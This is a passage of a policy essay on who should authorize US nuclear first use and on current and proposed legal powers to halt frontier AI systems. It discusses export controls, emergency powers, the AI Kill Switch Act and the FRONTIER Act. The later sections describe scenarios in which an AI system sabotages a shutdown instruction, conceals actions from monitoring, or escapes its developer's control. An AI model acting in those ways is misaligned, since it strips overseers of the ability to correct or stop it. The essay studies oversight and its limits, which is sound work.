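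That last argument is strong when the country is at peace, since a nuclear strike would then clearly start a war. It is weaker if Congress has already declared war, because the strike might then be part of a war Congress has approved. The bill would cover both situations. A narrower version, limited to strikes that start a new war, would probably be easier to defend in court, but it would not address Weaver's fear of a president who becomes erratic in wartime.

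A court might never settle the matter, because federal judges often decline to rule on disputes over war powers. Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion favors the reformers, since it says a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. But the Congressional Research Service found no clear answer on whether Congress can limit the use of weapons already in the arsenal.

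Singh thinks requiring cabinet officers to concur avoids most of these difficulties, because they would only confirm that an order was authentic and legal. Jonas and McWhorter also believe that a role for Congress would violate the separation of powers, though their own plan would ideally rest on a constitutional amendment. Until an amendment passes, their position is hard to keep consistent, because a statute requiring the defense secretary's agreement would also be Congress restricting the commander in chief. If Congress can't require its own approval, it is not obvious why it could require the secretary's. A president could avoid the problem by adopting the rule in an executive order, but the same president or a later one could revoke it.

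The Federation of American Scientists doubts both solutions. It thinks a veto for any second official is unlikely to survive a constitutional challenge. It also suggests that sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as nuclear weapons exist, which it offers as a reason to eliminate them. People who expect the weapons to remain still have to choose between an imperfect check and no check.

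### Delay, deadlock and deterrence

Singh's practical argument is that Congress is slow and divided. Lawmakers spent years trying to replace the 2001 authorization for the use of force against terrorists. In a nuclear crisis, the House might approve a strike while the Senate refused, and an enemy watching the debate might attack before it ended. A public vote would also reveal the plan. O'Hanlon's small panel, however, would be faster and more discreet.

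Supporters of the Markey–Lieu bill can reply that deadlock would mean no first strike, which is what they want when Congress cannot agree that one is necessary. Whether deadlock is a defect therefore depends on how often a nuclear first strike would be the right decision. Singh expects situations that might call for one to become more common as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Most reformers think such situations are very rare. If they are right, the occasional risk that Congress would block a justified strike seems easier to accept than the constant risk of an unwise order.

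Delay is a much weaker objection to involving cabinet officers. They travel with secure communications, and Singh thinks a short pause would do no harm except perhaps before a strike meant to prevent an imminent attack. Peters acknowledges a trade-off between speed and restraint, and argues that no law could limit the president's authority while leaving it unlimited in an emergency.

On deterrence, Singh cites the 1991 Gulf War, when Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, a president could not make such a threat credibly unless Congress had openly authorized the strike beforehand. But as Singh notes, the administration had privately ruled out using nuclear weapons, and analysts disagree about whether the warning worked. In that case, the bill would have deprived the president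 of a bluff. Bluffs can be useful and may reassure some allies, but losing one is less serious than being unable to launch a strike the country needed. Requiring the defense secretary's agreement would weaken deterrence less, because an enemy could not know in advance that the secretary would refuse.

### If the second person is missing

The Federation of American Scientists warns that the country could be unable to respond to an attack if the designated official is dead, ill or out of contact, or disagrees with the president. This is the main reason reformers exempt retaliation. The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only to first use, because the president can usually wait an hour to find someone.

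Peters says that the defense secretary would "almost certainly be reachable during a crisis." Other plans make more allowance for officials who can't be reached. Betts and Waxman would let deputies stand in, and O'Hanlon's panel needs only a majority. Jonas and McWhorter's draft turns to the deputy defense secretary if the secretary is unavailable, and to the secretary of state if the Senate has confirmed no one to either defense post. It excludes acting officials, so a president could not fill a vacancy with a loyalist who had never faced a Senate vote. The draft provides no substitute for the vice president, so if the vice president died or could not be reached, it seems no one could approve a first strike until a successor took office or communications returned.

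### Officials the president can dismiss

A president could fire a defense secretary who refused to agree and ask someone else. The Federation of American Scientists raises this problem and also objects that an unelected official would gain what amounts to a veto. These criticisms conflict, since the first implies that the check would be weak and the second that it would be strong. In practice, its strength would depend on whether the particular secretary was willing to refuse the president, which is a poor basis for a safeguard.

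Singh answers that a dismissal would be politically damaging and very visible. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Nixon got his way but never recovered politically. Singh hopes the prospect of such a "political massacre", which he says would be infinitely preferable to a nuclear one, would discourage a president from giving a bad order.

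However, Nixon did find someone willing to fire the prosecutor, so the earlier refusals only delayed him. The Watergate investigation later resumed under a new prosecutor, but nobody can undo a nuclear strike after the public reacts. Delaying a strike might still be valuable if advisers used the time to change the president's mind.

In their article, Jonas and McWhorter would forbid the president to fire an official for refusing consent, but their draft statute omits this protection. A law that stopped presidents from dismissing a defense secretary would probably face its own constitutional challenge. Requiring the vice president's consent is the better solution, since the president cannot fire the vice president. But vice presidents usually owe their place on the ticket to the president, and many hope for the president's support in a later campaign.

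Legal certification looks especially vulnerable to loyalty to the president. *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, an Executive Functions essay by a co-author of the presidential reform book *After Trump*, argues that the current administration is organized to approve whatever the president decides. When the administration's lawyers found strikes on boats lawful, they accepted President Trump's claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. An attorney general who treated a nuclear order the same way would certify it. Singh proposes that senators examine nominees more carefully, but this would work only if the Senate were willing to reject some of them.

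### The 2026 debate over Iran

These arguments became more urgent after the United States launched a campaign of strikes against Iran on February 28, 2026. In January Trump had told the New York Times that the only limit on his global power was "My own morality. My own mind." Peters used the war to promote his bill in early April. A day later, the Union of Concerned Scientists urged Congress to act because it believed the administration was alluding to nuclear first use, in *Congress Must Restrain the Trump Administration from Nuclear Weapons First Use* (Radio Free, 2026). In May, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that Trump shows many of the psychological traits that may lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

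The appeals intensified before the midterm elections in November. In its *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026), Back from the Brink sought support for a statement to Congress about what it described as threats to use the weapons after the vote. Two days later more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026) reported that the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson had also warned that Trump might consider a nuclear strike.

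Congress tried to limit the conventional war. In June the Senate approved a House resolution on Iran, the first such measure to pass both chambers (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*, 2026). It relied on a provision of the 1973 War Powers Resolution that lets Congress order an end to hostilities. A letter that Demand Progress (2026) published in July accused the administration of escalating instead of complying. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, likewise wrote that Trump had defied Congress. The House voted for limits a third time in September, but the earlier votes had not stopped the war (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*, 2026). In November the Senate rejected another attempt despite Republican frustration with the war (CBS News, *Iran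 war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, 2026).

The June measure was legally weaker than the Markey–Lieu bill would be, so what happened with it may be less discouraging for plans that rely on Congress than it looks. It was a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president for a signature. Since 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down a similar kind of congressional veto, lawyers have doubted that such a resolution can bind the president. A spending ban enacted as an ordinary law would have a firmer legal basis, and officers who ignored it would run a clearer risk.

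The two approaches also differ in who has to win a vote. Opponents of the Iran war needed majorities in both chambers to stop something the president was already doing. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, the president would need majorities in both chambers before starting a nuclear attack. A Senate too divided to restrain the president might well fail to authorize the strike. The bill's requirement would work only if the president obeyed the law, and the events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that.

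Such a law was unlikely to pass even during the war. The Executive Functions essay described statutory reform as "not on the table" and called instead for Congress to press the White House about its aims, including the most extreme scenarios. This would again be a form of consultation, and Congress would have to demand it.

### Public unease

In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, conducted before the Iran war, 61% of Americans said sole authority made them at least "somewhat" uncomfortable. The survey is evidence of unease with the current system, but it does not show which replacement people would prefer or whether they would accept the delay it would bring.

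People who are uncomfortable with one person's power to launch nuclear weapons may also support using them. In a 2017 study that Singh cites, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imagined war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would spare large numbers of US troops. A majority supported the strike even though it would kill 100,000 civilians. In discussing the president's incentives, Singh concludes that if the public approved of the strike, Congress would be unlikely to remove a president who had ordered it illegally.

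## What does the record show about lone and joint decisions?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the evidence on who should decide comes mostly from occasions when someone came close to using one, or when officials feared that a president might. The documents on these episodes support weaker claims than the popular accounts, which usually credit one brave person or one wise rule. In some cases it is unclear whether any rule was involved.

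### The submarine B-59, 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba in October 1962, each carrying a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On October 27, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to make it surface. The US had told the Soviet government what the signal meant, but the submarine commanders later said they never got the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012). B-59's batteries were nearly flat, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow.

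In the usual telling, Savitsky wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo but needed the consent of two other senior officers. One agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, refused. That would be a clear case of concurrence, with a single refusal preventing a nuclear attack. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) includes this version but warns that the exact details are controversial.

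The main witness, Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, mentions consultation but no vote. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he says Savitsky ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and shouted "We're going to blast them now!", but then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, add that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

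Later testimony from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, places the greatest danger after B-59 had surfaced. In an interview summarized by the National Security Archive (2022), he said that US aircraft flew low over B-59 with searchlights on and guns firing, and that Savitsky, dazzled, thought the war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. In the Peace News account, which draws on the historian Serhii Plokhy, Savitsky reached the control room and gave the order before Arkhipov stopped him.

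The rule itself is even harder to establish. Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes unanimity as a promise the three officers made to each other in case they lost contact with Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* calls the instructions vague and adds that a designated officer on each boat held the only keys for loading the weapon. On another submarine, a security officer told the captain that arming the torpedo required permission from headquarters.

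The historian Sergey Radchenko doubts the whole Arkhipov story. He points out in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024) that it rests on oral history, and that he found nothing about it in files Russia declassified in 2022. He concedes that the lack of records proves nothing. The commanders also left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962, apparently to keep it secret.

If Orlov or Ketov is right, Arkhipov's presence mattered more than any formal veto, and Savitsky might have backed down even if he had held sole authority. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov also had better information because he could see the American signal lamp. If the popular version is right, the number of people who had to agree was decisive, since a rule that required only the captain and the political officer would have let them fire. A strict requirement for Moscow's permission would have prevented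 a launch in every version, because nobody on board could reach Moscow. It would also have made the torpedo useless in a real war if communications failed.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted that drawback on land. Radchenko says that when Khrushchev learned President Kennedy was about to announce a naval blockade, he cabled his commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons. There was a danger that fighting might start before the cable arrived.

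### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command center for the Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov, who had no power to launch anything, judged it a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the main reason he later gave was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

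Petrov became known as the man who saved the world, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats that description. The research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) calls his conduct commendable but disputes that the world depended on it. It says at least three more command centers would have assessed the warning before anyone acted on it, and one of them would certainly have recognized the error. Even if all of them had missed it, the General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, and the missiles would have stayed in place until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Radchenko considers the evidence for this episode somewhat unreliable too.

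Petrov made his judgment alone, but the strongest protection was a rule requiring evidence of actual detonations before a launch. If followed, that rule would have guarded against both a nervous duty officer and a nervous leader. Requiring two leaders to agree would have added less, because both would have been looking at the same false data. Petrov's decision could have been critical if the policy had been to fire on satellite warning alone. If the missiles had been real, his decision would have left his superiors with several fewer minutes to respond.

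The United States had a similar scare in June 1980, when a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report a massive Soviet attack. Nichols recounts in *The President's Weapon* that Brzezinski prepared to wake Carter but waited for confirmation, and that the aide then called back to say it was a false alarm. As with Petrov, an official below the decision-maker gave someone time to check the facts.

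### Schlesinger and Nixon's last days, 1974

In the summer of 1974, Richard Nixon was facing impeachment and drinking too much. He told two members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes, millions of people will be dead," as one of them recalled. Nichols thinks Nixon was probably trying to convey the burden of the office rather than make a threat.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly asked General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to monitor all orders reaching military units. The story came out within weeks of Nixon's resignation in August. Pearls and Irritations quotes a Washington Post report that Schlesinger and the chiefs had watched for orders "outside the normal chain of command." TIME quotes Schlesinger as later telling the journalist Seymour Hersh that he "was not going to run risks with the future of the United States."

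These accounts describe both a fear that Nixon might order a nuclear strike and a fear that he might use troops to stay in office. Some of the evidence fits the second fear better. Taylor, for example, describes Schlesinger's worry that the head of the Marine Corps might go along with a White House request for action.

Historians disagree about how much of this happened. According to a History News Network article, no documents corroborate Schlesinger's version and other officials contradict it. But the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, credits him with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. Neither account shows that Schlesinger stopped a nuclear order, and there is no good evidence that Nixon ever tried to give one.

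We therefore cannot tell from the episode whether the safeguard would have worked. If Schlesinger did tell officers to check with him first, he created an informal concurrence requirement with no basis in law. An officer with a genuine order from Nixon would have had to choose between the president and the defense secretary. A statute requiring the secretary's agreement would have spared the officer that choice, though Nixon could have evaded it by replacing Schlesinger first. A secret check is harder to evade but also harder for Congress or voters to control, and a less scrupulous secretary could use one to block a legitimate order.

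### General Milley, January 2021

On January 8, 2021, two days after a mob of President Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. She was worried about Trump's state of mind. Milley said he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He told her that the president had sole authority to launch nuclear weapons but "doesn't launch them alone."

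Milley then went over the launch procedures with senior officers. The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* quotes his reported instructions: "No matter what you're told, you do the procedure." He added that he was part of that procedure. According to a 2021 book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he had each officer confirm this aloud and took the answers as an oath. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the book describes him as knowingly "pulling a Schlesinger."

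Milley's account is much milder. He gave Congress a memorandum to set out the facts (Milley, 2021, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*). In it, he denied trying to change the process or usurp authority, and said he immediately told the acting defense secretary about Pelosi's call, according to CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021). In testimony that Rev (2021) transcribed, he described a short meeting to refresh everyone on the procedures.

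Gen. Mark Milley had no legal veto over a nuclear launch. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021), in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, explain that Defense Department guidelines give the chairman only a part in the discussion before a launch decision. Milley said he was reminding officers of an existing duty to consult. Woodward and Costa describe something closer to requiring his agreement, because an officer who had promised to involve him might have held up an order until he came on the line.

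Trump gave no launch order, so neither version was tested. The difference would have mattered most in a surprise attack, since a promise to wait for the chairman could delay retaliation if nobody could find him. A law requiring a civilian official's consent to first use would have addressed Pelosi's concern more directly, without relying on a general to decide the limits of his role.

### Putting volunteers in the president's place

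Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation to try to observe the decision directly. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the president's code card. As D'Agostino (2022) describes in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, an alarm sounds, an officer takes the player, who acts as president, to a secure room, and a clock begins counting down from 15 minutes. Early-warning systems indicate that nuclear missiles are approaching. The player can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

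Weiner and Kütt ran the study from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. It consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Kütt gave an early summary of the results in The Guardian's *15 minutes to save the world*: "Most people picked an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond." Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. The project's description does not give the number of participants, and neither researcher gave percentages in these accounts. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews for other researchers to use (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

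One possible explanation is that the listed options steered people toward a strike. Weiner tested this in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people declined to launch when the list explicitly included that option. Those who switched had tended to favor the strike with the fewest deaths, which suggests that some participants wanted to refuse but did not think of it.

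The psychologist Paul Slovic, Daniel Post of the Naval War College and colleagues found a related effect in a scenario about a war with Iran. When people could choose a larger strike, a smaller strike or no strike, some who would otherwise have refused to strike chose the smaller one because it looked mild by comparison. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) compares such effects to the biases that influence what people buy in supermarkets.

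These experiments are better evidence about briefings than about the number of deciders. Each volunteer in the simulation acted alone, and the researchers did not compare individuals with pairs or committees. A second person who saw the same list under the same time limit might make the same mistake. Nichols warns that under time pressure, groupthink can be as dangerous as one person's frenzied judgment. The volunteers also had little of a president's preparation, and no real lives were at stake. Their scenario involved retaliation, which most of the proposed reforms exempt.

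The finding about options probably applies to other emergency decisions, including a halt of AI systems, though none of these studies tested that. An official whose staff presented three ways to shut a system down might overlook the option of leaving it on. Requiring every briefing to include the option of doing nothing would take almost no time, whoever makes the decision.

### Who must agree in other countries

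Other nuclear powers have a wider range of arrangements. Most have made some official statement about who decides, as Russia did in its 2024 nuclear doctrine and India in a January 2003 announcement, but none has published its full procedure.

| Country | Official position | Inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president decides | The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases too, but it is unclear whether either must agree |
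| China | The Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces | AI Frontiers describes the chairman as the only person with launch authority, while Singh describes a more collective decision |
| Britain | Only the prime minister can authorize use | It is unclear whether the chief of the defence staff could block an order |
| France | The president decides, and the chief of the defense staff has the order carried out | No second person appears to have a veto |
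| India | A Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, must authorize use | Its members are probably senior ministers, and its voting rule is not public |
| Pakistan | A National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, which the prime minister chairs, controls the weapons | Many analysts believe the army has the decisive voice |

China shows how uncertain these classifications are. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the leader of the Communist Party, who also chairs the commission, holds the power alone under a "Chairman Responsibility System." India and Pakistan look like the clearest examples of joint decision-making, but if a council never contradicts its chair, the chair is closer to consulting it than to needing its agreement.

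Recent wars do not help to compare the two models either. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 without using nuclear weapons, and Russia has not used any in Ukraine. Deterrence, fear of escalation and the leaders' personalities could each explain this restraint, regardless of the formal rules.

### How much weight the record can bear

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is compatible with a wide range of risks. Even if the chance of nuclear use had been 3.6% every year, the world would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without it (0.964^81 ≈ 0.05). Dividing that history among countries with different rules leaves even less evidence about each one, so the absence of nuclear attacks under both sole and joint authority in that period cannot show which is safer.

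The four historical cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because they ended well and because someone told the story, often decades later. If needing a second signature discouraged a leader from proposing a strike, historians may have no record of it. They may also have no record of a lone leader who considered a strike and decided against it.

The record also includes no case in which a country needed to launch and a second person wrongly prevented it. The cases therefore offer some support for having informed colleagues present and for checking warnings against independent evidence, but almost no evidence about the harm a veto could do when action is necessary. Britain formally consented to the bombing of Japan, so involving a second government did not prevent the only nuclear attacks in war.

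## Who can order an AI halt today, and what would proposed laws change?

Congress has never passed a law specifically for halting AI systems. An official who wanted to stop one today would have to use a power written for trade, war production or some other purpose. The president probably could not do it on constitutional authority alone. In 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Jackson opinion that supports the nuclear reformers' argument comes from that case. A nuclear launch may fall within the president's role as commander in chief, but shutting down a private company's software almost certainly needs a statute.

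Courts may also want that statute to be explicit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no federal agency has the power to license AI models and that Congress would have to grant it. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. A nationwide halt would surely be such a decision, so a court might reject one based on a broad reading of an old law, even if it had already been in effect for a week or two.

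### Export-control letters

The June order to Anthropic most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that Act, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The requirement applies immediately, and the department does not have to seek public comment first. It has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

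The power also applies inside the United States, because Commerce's rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. The department has a form of sole authority, since it can send a letter without anyone else's agreement. The Act also exempts such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies.

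It is doubtful whether the letters can cover the use of a model over the internet. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things they might restrict. A control on a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fits the law best but would not affect ordinary users, since the weights never leave the company's servers. It would mainly shut out the company's foreign employees, who might be needed to fix the problem. A control on dangerous outputs is arguably lawful, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access.

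Commerce could send a letter to every major developer, but this would cause a nationwide halt only if the developers cut off Americans too. Anthropic did, but a company that could reliably check its customers' citizenship could keep serving Americans under the same order.

President Trump also signed an executive order in June that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. Companies that take part give the government access for up to 30 days, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. A review may lead a company to delay a release, but it doesn't give the government the power to order a halt.

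### The president's emergency powers

Three older laws give emergency powers directly to the president. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president must also consult Congress beforehand whenever possible, but does not need its approval. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner only with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

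This law might work against a foreign AI service, or against an American model that foreign hackers had stolen. It fits poorly if an American company loses control of a model in its own data center, because that threat is domestic. The Act also protects the exchange of informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, and an AI company could make a similar argument. A president might stretch the Act to cover every developer with foreign customers or investors, but such a halt would be vulnerable in court.

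Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to put defense orders first and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Presidents have delegated much of this power to department heads, who can use it without anyone else's agreement. The Act is better suited to making companies produce something than to making them stop. In 2023 President Biden used it to order AI developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. An administration could perhaps partly halt AI by reserving data centers for defense work. But the Act allows controls on the general civilian market only for scarce materials that are essential to defense, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

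The broadest of the three is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. After proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States, the president may close any facility for wire communication in the country without anyone else's agreement. The cables into a data center seem likely to count as such facilities. If they do, the president could cut off every large AI service at once, which is closer to a nationwide halt than anything else in US law.

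Using section 706 to disconnect data centers would also disrupt the hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on them, and the model could keep running without a connection. An AI system that has escaped its developer's control may not amount to a threat of war unless officials suspect that another country is behind it. No president has used section 706 to shut down internet services, so nobody knows how a court would respond.

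### Carrying out an order

Officials may have the legal power to order a halt but be unable to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists six escalating responses to a system that has escaped control, from monitoring it to cutting off the electricity. The fifth is to force internet companies to disconnect the system. The paper describes the legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both, and the attempt could fail if even one connection were missed.

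Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. On-site backup power also kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, so an official with sole authority on paper might need a judge's consent in practice.

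They are thinking mainly of a moderately dangerous system in a known location. In a civilizational emergency, they expect officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. This is plausible but a weak basis for planning, since officials may disagree about whether an emergency is that severe.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, would add a power designed for AI. The U.S. House of Representatives text would let the homeland security secretary issue an order after determining, "in consultation with" the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes the bill as authorizing all three officials to step in, but only the homeland security secretary can give the order.

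The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Involving the director adds technical expertise but no independent check, because the agency is part of the secretary's own department. The bill does not specify the form of the consultation, so a short phone call to each official might be enough. It also does not provide for a deputy if one of them is unreachable.

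A covered incident is any of four events, as long as it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
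- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second event requires any harm. A model that hid one action from its monitoring software would qualify even if nobody had suffered. But an incident must already have occurred, which rules out a purely preventive halt. If tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the secretary would have to wait until a qualifying incident occurred outside the tests.

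The bill would therefore probably not have authorized the June halt, although Lieu's office gave that order as a reason for the bill. The government was worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards and misuse the models. Misuse by a person may not count as a model pursuing its own goal, and nobody has reported deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires. If the same worry arose after the bill passed, officials might well use export controls again.

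The bill's coverage is also fairly narrow. It applies to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Broadband Breakfast noted that one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, which is a second reason the bill might not have applied. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and loses control of it, while the original developer cannot turn it off. The firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and an order to the developer would accomplish nothing.

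### What happens after an order under the bill

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The secretary could suspend particular accounts, end all access or shut the system down. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as it can and confirm that it has complied. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

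A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, though federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they hear a case.

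The secretary would also have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for it. As with Peters's nuclear bill, lawmakers would be informed but would have no vote, and a halt would have no expiry date.

These steps consist of consultation followed by review. The bill also doesn't allow a nationwide halt through a single order, because each order goes only to "the covered entity at issue." If five companies' models shared a dangerous flaw and only one had caused an incident, the secretary could halt that company's model but would have to leave the other four running.

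The secretary might also act late, because a company has 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. If a model were copying itself to other computers, that delay could matter far more than the time needed to consult two officials. Requiring quicker reports would reduce the risk of a missed halt without giving anyone more power.

Some critics object to requiring a switch at all. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that it would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a government-backed 1990s encryption device that gave investigators built-in access, and researchers soon found a flaw in it. A shutdown mechanism could likewise attract attackers. A shutdown could also disrupt critical infrastructure itself, and the bill partly addresses this danger by requiring the department to consider it when writing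 the rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a rival bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on the same day as Lieu's. It would give the power to the commerce secretary instead. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary would also appoint, but could issue an order without "the concurrence of the Under Secretary."

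The trigger is a present or impending catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. Because no harm has to have happened yet, the commerce secretary could act earlier than the homeland security secretary could under Lieu's bill. But the power would not cover a model that deceived its monitors without threatening a catastrophe.

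According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, developers would have to report many incidents that involve no harm, while the government could act only on large ones. Most reports would be due within 72 hours. Developers would also have to notify law enforcement within 24 hours if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The government would therefore learn of problems much sooner than under Lieu's bill.

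The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Renewal is not ratification, because the same official can grant it, but having to give new reasons every three months should make it harder to keep an unneeded halt in place by inertia.

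A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. An order could also cover a company's development and internal use of a model, which would close the gap for unreleased models. Each order would still have to name a developer and its models. The secretary could send orders to several developers at once, but only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk in each case. That would be easier than waiting for an incident at every company, but it would not amount to a single nationwide order.

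Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, whether through an export-control letter or a homeland security order. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the two departments might have to argue about whether a rogue model posed such a risk before anyone knew who had the authority to halt it.

### Anthropic's draft and the courts

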